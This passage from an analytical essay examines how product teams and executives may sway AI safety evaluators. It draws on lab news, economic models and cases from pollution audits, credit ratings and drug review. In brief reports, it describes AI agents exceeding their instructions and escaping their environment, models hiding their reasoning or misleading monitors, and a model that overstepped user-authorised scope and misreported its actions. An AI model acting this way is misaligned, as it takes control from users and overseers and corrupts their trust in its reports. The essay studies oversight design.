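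That doesn't prove the reply to the emails caused the attack. The employees may have been writing about different tests, and better monitoring might have missed the agents anyway. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which at least addresses the type of problem the employees described.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared some models were too dangerous to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of these sources wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that multiple employees worried that executives would put profit ahead of safety and had lost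 touch with how severe the risks were.

With that many sources, the fear is probably real and fairly common, but their number is much weaker evidence that it is justified. These employees were predicting what executives would do, and accounts of the report include no example of executives overruling them on a release. The models are also secret, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they are, as Inc. Russia points out.

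OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could strengthen security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says the report included no response from executives to the specific charge about profit.

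The report's sources said some internal models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In future disputes, an evaluator who suspects this would have weaker evidence than one who can count completed break-ins. If Anton found only that a model seemed to be hiding something, Ruth could dispute it in good faith, and he would struggle to answer her. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had the same difficulty.

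### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, and it did not always tell them honestly what it had done.

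Jain also said that a model that stops at every obstacle is safe in one sense but lazy, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at pressing on, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The persistence that made the model more useful was hard to separate from the behaviour that worried the researchers. Anyone who wanted the launch therefore had a respectable argument for it, but there is no public record of whether a product manager made that argument, or to whom.

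OpenAI's delay of a new AI model is good evidence that its safety staff can stop a launch. A named official gave specific reasons, and *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns the company's researchers had voiced. The timing must have been bad for OpenAI, since Altman was due to speak at its annual developer conference the next day.

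The researchers may have won partly because safety and commercial interests favored the same decision that week. AI executives were due to meet President Trump that Tuesday, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. With so much attention on the company, a launch that went wrong would have been unusually damaging.

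The decision also did not follow from a published threshold, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none for honesty or for staying within a user's permission. Withholding the model is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. But outsiders can't see what standard OpenAI applied, so they could not have known if it had lowered that standard slightly and released the model.

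OpenAI's slowdown on the earlier Astra model in August 2026 is easier to check, because the framework required the slowdown once the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a group of more than 40 organisations because of what it could do for hackers (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Restricting access is a common way to settle such a conflict, since the company can put the model to some use while the evaluators' worst case becomes less likely.

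### Two formal delays and no pushback

Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can require the company to halt a release. He testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

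Kolter was under oath, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported the same number. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the company's own board, so he is more independent than most of its directors. Still, he was describing the performance of a committee he leads, in a trial that had put OpenAI's safety conduct in question. Not For Private Gain calls it encouraging that the committee has used its powers but notes that the public doesn't know when or why.

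The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, that the committee asks only for delays it expects to get, or that managers and evaluators settle the hard arguments before a model reaches the committee. Kolter's answer also doesn't cover pressure on lower-level staff, which he might not hear about.

The requests for information are probably the more interesting part of his testimony. A committee that asks for more data delays the launch without having to declare the model unsafe, and managers can supply the data without admitting that anything was wrong. Anton could similarly tell Ruth that he needs another ten days of testing, provided someone has given him the authority to take them.

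OpenAI announced one delay that might be one of the two. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, the company planned to publish for anyone to download. A week before the planned launch, he said the team needed more time for safety tests and did not know how long they would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Nobody has said publicly whether the committee asked for this delay. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so even a product team keen to launch would have had reason to accept it.

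### Few people ask for a different finding

In the invented release, the model completed seven of 40 simulated break-ins. If the real cases are any guide, nobody would ask Anton to report only four, so any finding he wrote would be honest. But an executive might tell him that the lawyers had exempted this version from testing, which would leave him with no finding to write. The company might instead give him two days rather than ten, or tell him to skip the extra monitoring because it would slow the tests down. Or he might report all seven, and the chief executive might decide that enthusiastic early users mattered more.

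A rule that only forbade asking evaluators to change a finding would therefore have caught none of these cases. It would not have applied to the GPT-4o timetable, or to Altman's alleged remark about the lawyers, which went to another executive rather than an evaluator. A useful rule would have to cover decisions about whether a review applies, how long it lasts and what it includes, as well as what people say to evaluators about results.

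In these accounts, the people whom staff accuse of putting the launch first are mostly executives, and product managers barely appear. Executives have legitimate authority over schedules and releases, which makes their influence harder to call improper. The chief executive is entitled to choose a launch date, and whoever approved the April 2025 update was entitled to disagree with the testers. A rule on contact with evaluators that covered product teams but exempted senior management would miss the people who seem to have had the most influence.

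In at least two cases, the warning also reached the people in charge. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o were considered in the decision to launch, and the emails about monitoring went straight to top executives. Better communication would not have helped much in either case. Requiring the people in charge to write down why they were overriding the warning might have helped, because "we need to release on time" would look weak to a board committee if it were the only reason given.

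### Cases that never become public

In a hypothetical year, commercial staff at each of two developers put pressure on evaluators 20 times. At the first company, the evaluators give way only once, and an angry colleague leaks the story. At the second, they give way 19 times, and their one refusal causes a row that also reaches the press. Each company gets one bad headline, so a reader who counted headlines would think the two were equally safe.

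Successful quiet pressure rarely becomes news because neither the executive who applied it nor the evaluator who gave in wants to describe it. The evaluator may not even think of it as pressure, particularly if she softened a sentence because she guessed what her manager wanted. Routine refusals also go unreported, because when a product manager asks for an exception and accepts the evaluator's no, there is little to report.

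The cases that did become public came out through unusual events. Murati testified because Musk sued, and she did so more than two years after the conversation she described. The same lawsuit revealed Kolter's two delays, although he had already led the committee for more than a year by November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI explained the April 2025 update after users had noticed the fault.

The emails about monitoring became news after the attack on Hugging Face. If the models had stayed in their intended environment, the same emails might have looked like an ordinary complaint about a busy schedule. Executives may have overridden many other warnings without harm, and they may have been right about some of them. They look more reckless than they are if judged only by the warnings that preceded a disaster, and more careful than they are if judged by the launch delays they choose to announce,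 since a company gets credit for those.

The concentration of known cases at OpenAI is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Several of its current and former leaders have testified under oath in a lawsuit, and many of its employees have talked to reporters. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have fewer reported conflicts because fewer occur there or because fewer leak. The known cases are good evidence of how influence can work, but they don't show how often it does. We would learn more about that from even an anonymous yearly count of requests, refusals and changed findings from each developer than from another leak.

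## Does hearing the commercial side improve the judgement or distort it?

A developer could prevent some of these conflicts by forbidding commercial staff to talk to evaluators, but it would lose what they know about the product. Whether hearing them improves a finding depends mainly on how selectively they present evidence and whether anyone is looking for evidence on the other side. Economists have modelled simple cases, and other researchers have measured what happened with pollution auditors, credit raters, drug reviewers and students giving paid advice. None of these people evaluated AI models, so the results apply to Anton only by analogy, some more closely than others.

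### What the product team knows

Ruth may know that the launch version checks a customer's identity before switching on its network tools, or that engineers added a filter last week that stops half of the requests in Anton's test. If Anton tested the model without these safeguards, he has overstated the residual risk, and he might never find out unless she tells him. She can also tell him what customers ask the model to do, which helps him judge whether his 40 simulated networks resemble real ones.

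But some of what she knows probably suggests that the result is too lenient. Perhaps customers will be able to leave the model running for eight hours, while Anton's test stopped after one. She has less reason to mention that, and may not even think of it, because she is looking for reasons the result is too harsh.

When evaluators wrongly block a release, customers go without a useful product. If the model is good at finding security holes, people who would have used it to repair them go without it too. Evaluators who stop a launch because of a faulty test also lose some of the authority they will need when a later test is sound.

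Suppose a developer thinks that releasing an unsafe model is seven times as bad as withholding a safe one. It should then release a model if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in eight. At one in eight, the model is seven times as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the expected harm from releasing it equals the expected harm from withholding it. For a model that could help kill thousands of people, the ratio would be far higher than seven and the limit far lower. Still, as long as withholding a safe model does some harm, true evidence that a model is safer than it looked is worth having.

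### Two opposed advocates and one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) showed why an organisation may learn more by giving the search for evidence to two people who want opposite things, as a court does, than by giving it to one neutral person.

In their theory, a decision-maker has a default choice, and there may be evidence for departing from it in either direction. Evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the default in place. The decision-maker can't observe how much effort people put into searching for evidence, and she can't pay them for the evidence itself, so she has to base their pay on the decision.

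An AI developer's default might be to release a model only to a few vetted customers. Evidence of safety would support a full release, and evidence of danger would support withholding the model. Suppose that searching for either kind of evidence costs an investigator 10,000 dollars' worth of effort and has a 30 per cent chance of finding something useful, independently of the other search.

If the company hires one investigator, it can't reward him for the default, because he could earn that by doing nothing. So it pays him a bonus when the decision is either to release fully or to withhold. Searching one side gives him a 30 per cent chance of the bonus. Searching both gives him a 42 per cent chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because he gets the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it sometimes produces evidence that cancels what he already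 had. To make that search worth 10,000 dollars to him, the company has to offer a bonus of 10,000 ÷ 0.12, or about 83,300 dollars. On average it will pay him 35,000 dollars for 20,000 dollars' worth of effort.

Now suppose the company hires two advocates, and each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins if they find something and their opponent doesn't, which happens 21 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A bonus of about 47,600 dollars makes the search worthwhile. The company expects to pay each advocate 10,000 dollars, so it gets the same evidence for 15,000 dollars less.

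The gap grows as searching becomes more productive. If each search has a 50 per cent chance of success, the lone investigator has a 50 per cent chance of the bonus whether he searches one side or both, so no bonus, however large, will make him search both. He also has a reason to hide evidence, because he earns nothing if he reports findings on both sides. If an advocate leaves something out, the opposing advocate would be glad to supply it.

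Anton differs somewhat from the investigator in this theory. He gets a salary, he probably cares about his work, and the company can check whether he ran all 40 tasks. These things can make a neutral person search both sides without a bonus. The theory therefore shows that neutrality alone won't produce a thorough search, but not that a developer should abolish neutral evaluators.

The result also depends on someone paying both advocates. At most companies that sell AI models, someone in Ruth's job already has a bonus and shares that reward her for arguing for the launch, but nobody is paid to build the case against it. Suppose that in the example only Ruth, the advocate for full release, looks for evidence. She finds useful evidence in 30 of every 100 cases, and the chief executive, who has heard no case against a full release, approves it. In nine of those 30, a paid opponent would have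 found evidence against it, and the release would have stayed restricted. In another 21 cases, Ruth finds nothing, but a paid opponent would have found grounds for withholding the model altogether. Paying only Ruth therefore changes 30 of the 100 decisions, always towards a wider release.

A later model, *Partisan Advocates*, makes this imbalance look harder to avoid. It shows that a decision-maker can hire partisan agents for less than impartial ones, especially under a system of advocacy. Ruth already wants the launch, so the company hardly needs to pay her extra to argue for it. By the same reasoning, the cheapest opponent would be someone who already worries about the model, and such people aren't scarce if the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are right.

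Giving that job to Anton would be a mistake. If his pay rose when a launch failed, his finding would deserve as much suspicion as Ruth's memo. The theory needs two people to argue and a third to judge, so a developer that wants the benefits of advocacy has to add an opponent and keep the evaluator neutral.

### One reported pass out of five runs

Ruth can mislead Anton by choosing what to tell him, even when everything she says is true. Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of models like this one are unsafe, that a safe model always passes a certain test, and that an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a single run by luck.

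Before the test, the chance that the model is unsafe is 30 per cent. The product team runs the test once, and the model passes. That could have happened in two ways:

- The model is unsafe and got lucky: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
- The model is safe: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

The total chance of a pass is 0.76, so the chance that a model with one pass is unsafe is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or 7.9 per cent. That is below the limit of one in eight, so the developer can release the model.

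Now suppose the team ran the test five times and told Anton only that the model had passed. An unsafe model fails all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. It therefore passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.328, or 0.672, and the team then has a pass to report. The two routes to that report are now:

- The model is unsafe and passed at least once: 0.3 × 0.672 = 0.202.
- The model is safe: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

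The chance that the model is unsafe is 0.202 ÷ 0.902, or 22.4 per cent, which is well over the limit. Anton has received the same true message, but the model is almost three times as likely to be unsafe, and more runs would raise that chance further.

| Runs made | Unsafe models that pass at least once | Chance the model is unsafe after one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 36% | 13.4% |
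| 5 | 67.2% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 27.7% |

With enough runs, the chance approaches the 30 per cent Anton started with, and the reported pass means nothing. A single hidden extra run is enough to take this model over the limit.

The extra tests would have nearly settled whether the model was safe, but the team lost most of that information by not reporting all the results. A single failure would have proved that the model was unsafe, because safe models always pass. Five passes out of five would have reduced the chance that it was unsafe to about 0.014 per cent.

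The calculation exaggerates the problem in some real tests. Safe models sometimes fail, and a fault in the test may let an unsafe model pass every time, so that repeating the run gives the team little to select from. But the calculation also assumes that Ruth can choose only among runs, when in practice she could also choose among versions of the model, settings and ways of scoring.

### Readers who assume the worst

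Anton can protect himself if he knows there were five runs. He asks for the other four, and if Ruth won't show him, he assumes that at least one was a failure. A team with five passes will then show him all five, because hiding any of them would make a safe model look unsafe. Once those teams show everything, Anton can conclude that a team that withholds a run had at least one failure.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when this kind of scepticism works, assuming the decision-maker can verify the information that interested parties provide. If she reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' interests, she may get all the relevant information even from one side. If she is less sophisticated or less well informed, hearing from competing parties generally isn't enough to make up for it, though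 it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

Anton surely knows what Ruth wants, but he may not know how many times she ran the test. Suppose half of all product teams run the test once and half run it five times, and all of them report just "a pass". If Anton can't tell which kind of team he is dealing with, an unsafe model produces that report with probability (0.2 + 0.672) ÷ 2, or 0.436. The model then has a 15.7 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is over the limit. He ought to refuse both kinds of team, including those that ran the test once and told him the whole truth. It is therefore in honest product managers' own interest to have every run recorded.

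Anton will also find it harder in practice than in theory to assume the worst whenever Ruth leaves something out, because she is a colleague he has lunch with. It is harder still if she outranks him. A standing rule that unreported runs count as failures would let him be sceptical without accusing her of anything.

Someone who discloses everything can still influence the result by choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to hold but must report the result honestly.

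With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an imperfect one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly.

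Ruth could do the same with a safety test. Suppose the developer releases any model whose chance of being unsafe is no more than one in eight, and Ruth can influence how hard the test is. Out of 1,000 models, 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe. A perfect test would allow 700 launches. A test that all the safe models and a third of the unsafe ones pass would allow 800, of which 100, or exactly one in eight, would be unsafe. Ruth gains 100 launches, all of unsafe models, even though everyone has seen every result.

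Few product managers have that much control over a test, and Anton can always add tasks of his own. But the example shows why watching for hidden results isn't enough. A contact log that starts when the results come in will leave out the conversations where people decided how many tasks there would be, how long the model would have for each and what would count as a pass. An argument from the product team may do the most good in those conversations, because it can fix a bad test before anyone knows whom the fix will favor, but it can also do the most unnoticed harm there.

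### Who pays the evaluator

These calculations show how an evaluator might go wrong, but not how often it happens. Probably the best measurement of how pay affects an evaluator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

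About half of the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more than the least accurate ones.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, but when engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent were. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit for that pollutant, where a false reading would attract the least attention. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance,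 and the plants cut their pollution.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms. This is strong evidence that the terms mattered, not just the auditors' character. Duflo and colleagues discuss an older worry that auditors closely involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The result partly answers that worry, since many of these auditors could be much more truthful when they had a financial reason to be.

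The old system had many formal rules. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose his licence. But the average fee that plants reported was about 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors presumably never took them. The trial paid 45,000 rupees. For AI developers, the lesson is that making evaluators independent does little good unless they have the budget to run the tests.

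The trial can't show which of the changes produced the effect, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements help less if a plant can still choose its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. So the trial is good evidence for combining independent pay with checks, but weak evidence that moving the evaluators' salaries to a different budget would achieve much by itself.

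The Gujarat case most resembles that of an outside evaluator whom a developer picks and pays. It is less like Anton's, because the company will pay his salary whatever budget it comes from. The nearest equivalent for him would be to keep Ruth and her managers away from his pay and from the choice of evaluator, and to have a separate team repeat a random sample of his tests. That team could establish whether the model completed seven break-ins but not whether seven is dangerous, whereas an engineer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit. The effect may also differ in size, since many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up their readings, and nobody has accused OpenAI's evaluators of that.

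Credit rating agencies offer a second comparison, because the companies that issue debt usually pay for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of firms rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Unlike the Gujarat study, this wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that ratings depend on the size of the client as well as on who pays.

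### Adjustments that nearly all go one way

Rating agencies also offer evidence on what happens when experts depart from a formal test result after talking to people with a stake in the outcome. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies rated thousands of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on their income in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, and the agency decides how large that tranche can be and still get the highest rating, AAA.

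Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes produced by one leading agency's software. They found that the agency frequently allowed a larger tranche than its software had produced. Their earlier working paper (2009) reports that 84 per cent of the adjustments were upward and that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the software implied.

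The agency increased the AAA share most for the deals that did worst in the software. In the lowest fifth, the software would have given AAA to 42.6 per cent of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

Griffin and Tang checked whether the adjustments reflected good judgement about things the software had left out, such as a deal's experienced manager or extra insurance. They found that these explanations didn't account for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, which is hard to explain if the raters were using information that the software had missed.

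The people selling the CDOs had several ways to influence a rating. They had free access to the agency's software, so they often knew roughly what result it would give before they asked for a rating. They could discuss the assumptions with the agency while it worked. If the two sides couldn't agree, the seller could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of the same market, found that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

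Neither study recorded the conversations, so they can't show that a banker talked a rater into a particular change. Written messages might not have shown it either. According to the 2009 working paper, US regulators reviewed more than two million emails and found little evidence of mishandling beyond a few embarrassing messages. A contact log at that agency might have shown almost nothing wrong, but comparing the software's answer with the final rating revealed a clear pattern.

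An AI developer should therefore keep Anton's first count as well as his last one, along with the reason for every change. Over 20 launches, the company can then see how many corrections made a model look safer. If most of them did, that wouldn't prove that anyone had done wrong, because the tests may have had more faults that made models look less safe than they were. But it would be a good reason to look for faults that made models look safer than they were. The company could also check whether the models with the largest corrections caused more incidents after release, as the CDOs with the largest corrections caused more trouble.

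An AI developer would need much longer to make that comparison. Griffin and Tang had 916 deals and a financial crisis that tested nearly all of them at once. A developer may launch only a handful of major models a year, and most won't cause a disaster even if the evaluators were too lenient. It would have to rely on smaller signs, such as how often customers get round a safeguard that the evaluators had described as strong.

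Another paper by Griffin and Tang, from 2011, offers some evidence on who should make the adjustments. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, it compared two teams at the same agency. The team that monitored CDOs after the sale judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them beforehand, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Distance from the deal therefore seems to have helped even within one agency. Regulators later made agencies separate their sales staff from their raters.

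### Approvals just before a deadline

A product team can also affect an evaluation through its timetable, without arguing about any result. The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the agency fees, and in return it aims to finish reviews within set times.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that once the FDA had deadlines for reviewing new drugs, its approvals bunched up in the weeks before them. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds that the manufacturer later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

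Those figures are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also soon disputed the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) presented another analysis of drug approvals and again linked time constraints to safety problems after drugs reached the market. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged that analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, and it is reasonable to doubt whether there is an effect at all.

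Even if the numbers are right, the deadline itself might be harmless. Reviewers may leave the most difficult drugs until last, in which case weak evidence about a drug would cause both the late approval and the later safety problem. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so these studies provide much weaker evidence about cause than the Gujarat trial.

I would be wrong, though, to ignore them, because the mechanism is so plausible.

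A reviewer who still has an open question two days before the deadline can answer it badly, drop it or miss the deadline, and missing the deadline is the only choice everyone notices. Anton would face the same choice, with much less time for the whole review. FDA reviewers had months, while the safety team for GPT-4o reportedly had a week.

A launch date can put pressure on evaluators even if nobody sends them a message, so the company should record when Anton learned of the date, which tests he had planned and which he hadn't finished. A developer could also check whether findings completed in the last days before a launch needed correction more often than earlier ones.

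### Admitting an interest

An easier remedy is to let commercial staff argue freely as long as they declare what they stand to gain. Anton could then make allowances for that interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using about 150 students and jars of coins.

Some students estimated how much money was in each of several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, got a better look and suggested a figure. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other groups, they earned more when it was too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this.

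Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested an estimate of about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed interest in a high estimate suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. Disclosure made the advice worse, and although the estimators discounted it more when they knew about the conflict, they didn't discount it enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

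The researchers suggest that an adviser may exaggerate more because he expects the listener to discount what he says. He may also feel morally free to exaggerate once he has given fair warning. Ruth could easily reason the same way if she began her message by saying that she obviously wants this launch.

Conditions at an AI company differ from those in the experiment, where the students were strangers playing for small sums and the estimators couldn't check the advice. Anton works with Ruth every month and can check the logs. If she exaggerates, he may well find out, and he will remember it at the next launch. Disclosure is therefore probably less harmful for him than it was for the estimators, though the experiment doesn't show that it would help.

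So Ruth's financial interest is one of the less useful things to record in a contact log, and Anton already knows about it. He can check an entry like "three of the seven tasks exposed a password", but to use one like "Ruth believes the test is unfair and holds shares", he has to guess how far to discount her opinion, which people seem to do badly.

### An experiment with evaluators

An AI developer could test its own evaluators fairly cheaply, so it wouldn't have to rely for long on evidence from coins and factories. It could plant 20 faults in the logs of an old evaluation. Ten would make the model look more dangerous than it is, like the exposed passwords, and ten would make it look safer, like a tool that crashed halfway through a break-in. The developer could then randomly assign its evaluators to three groups. One would get only the logs, another would also get a memo from a product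 manager, and the third would get the logs, that memo and a reply from someone arguing against the launch.

If the evaluators with the product manager's memo found more faults of both kinds, hearing the commercial side would have improved their judgement. If they found more of the faults that made the model look dangerous but fewer of the others, the memo would have distorted their judgement. The third group would show whether an opponent corrects this imbalance, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory suggests, or just gives the evaluators more to read.

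Such an experiment would measure the effect of arguments much better than the effect of pressure, because evaluators who know the model is old also know that their judgement can't delay a launch or annoy an executive. A developer would also need a fair number of evaluators, since with only five in each group, one unusually careful person could change the result.

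## How do other fields let interested parties speak to reviewers?

An AI developer that wants Anton to hear Ruth's argument about the passwords doesn't have to invent the rules, because investment banks, the US drug regulator and US administrative judges have all had to listen to people with a stake in the result. They all control the conversation, for example by putting a compliance officer in the room or making the listener publish what she heard, rather than relying on the reviewer's strength of character. Each system has failed at least once, and the oldest of the banks' safeguards has just ended.

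### Bankers and analysts

An investment bank earns fees by helping companies sell shares. It often also employs research analysts, who publish ratings to advise investors whether to buy those shares. A banker who hopes to win a company's business would like the bank's analyst to rate the company highly, much as Ruth would like Anton to pass the model.

In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with ten large firms over this conflict, and two more settled in 2004. The SEC alleged that the first ten had let their bankers inappropriately influence analysts from about mid-1999 until at least mid-2001. One complaint alleged that Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, had published research that contradicted negative views he expressed privately. The firms and Blodget neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The 2003 deal cost $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million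 for research from independent firms, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

The rules of conduct are in an appendix, the SEC's *Addendum A*. It required each firm to block all communication between bankers and analysts, then listed exceptions. Small talk was fine. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a deal had to follow a set route:

1. The banker asks what the analyst thinks of a proposed share sale. She has to ask through the head of research, or with a lawyer or compliance officer present.
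2. The analyst answers by the same route. They may discuss the merits of the deal, but she may not use the conversation to get him to find new deals for her.
3. If an internal committee is reviewing the deal, it may ask for the analyst's opinion too. The bankers may join that discussion, but the analyst must also get a chance to speak to the committee without them.
4. The analyst writes his report. The bankers have no say in whether he covers the company, how his managers evaluate him or what he earns.

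The third step is easy to overlook, but it is probably more useful to an AI developer than the chaperone. A chaperone can stop a banker from making a threat, but a junior analyst may still be unwilling to contradict a senior banker in person. Ten minutes alone with the committee gives the analyst a chance to say what he left out while the banker was present.

Firms had to keep a written log when an analyst briefed ten or more sales staff about a deal, or ten or more investors about a public offering. The addendum's section on firewalls required no such log when a compliance officer chaperoned an analyst's conversation with a banker. If the analyst and the banker later disagreed about what was said, the evidence would be whatever the compliance officer remembered or had chosen to write down.

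In 2009 the firms told the court that they wanted to drop all the remaining provisions, but they asked for less. One request was to let bankers and analysts discuss market trends without a chaperone. The SEC didn't oppose the firms' proposals, but Judge William Pauley rejected this one, as the SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010) records. He cited a former SEC chairman's testimony that banking and analyst jobs must not overlap, according to the legal blog SEC Actions. His caution seems sensible, because a conversation about the market for software shares can turn to one software company before a chaperone can join.

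### Rule 2241 and checking facts without seeing the rating

The settlement bound only twelve firms. In 2015 FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises, introduced a rule for the whole industry. The rule, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, requires firms to write and enforce their own policies but specifies much of what those policies must contain.

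Bankers may not review draft reports. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *WilmerHale Discusses a Bold New Regulatory Landscape for Research* (2015) explains that the previous rule only restricted this. Bankers also may not supervise analysts or influence their pay. Senior managers from outside investment banking set the research budget, and a committee without bankers approves each lead analyst's pay every year and records its reasons. No employee may retaliate, or threaten to, against an analyst for an unfavourable report. An employee who does so personally breaks the rule, even if the firm had a sound policy against it.

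The rule still lets staff outside investment banking, and the company the report covers, check sections of a draft for factual errors. Before they see anything, the analyst must give the complete draft to the legal or compliance department. The sections can't include the summary, the rating or the target price. If the analyst then wants to change the rating or the target, he must justify the change in writing and get written permission from legal or compliance. The firm keeps the drafts and the final version for three years.

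This is a clever arrangement because the people checking the facts don't know which corrections would help them, and compliance can compare the drafts from before and after the contact. It would work less well for Ruth. She could check Anton's description of the seven break-ins without seeing his conclusion, but she knows the limit is 10 per cent of 40 tasks, so she could work out the conclusion herself. A developer with a published threshold can't really hide the verdict from someone who has the data, but it can still keep the earlier draft to compare with the later one.

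### The end of the settlement

The twelve firms' special rules no longer apply. The firms still covered by the settlement asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the remaining rules, and the SEC consented on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, writes in *Time to Move On* that the court has since approved the change. Firms must still insulate analysts from bankers, but they can now decide when a conversation needs a chaperone.

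The banks had argued that the old rules restricted harmless contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) lists some of their examples. A banker might tell an analyst that an investor would like an introduction, which does sound harmless, or might listen in silence while an analyst questions a company's managers. The second example is less convincing, because an analyst may well ask gentler questions when he knows that a banker seeking the company's business is listening.

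Arthur Levitt, another former SEC chairman, objected to the change in the *Wall Street Journal*, particularly to the loss of the chaperones. Cook answers with a case in which analysts at several banks improperly helped their employers compete to manage a company's first public sale of shares. FINRA took action against analysts at firms under the settlement and at firms outside it. Cook concludes that the settlement had prevented nothing and that FINRA could punish the conduct without it.

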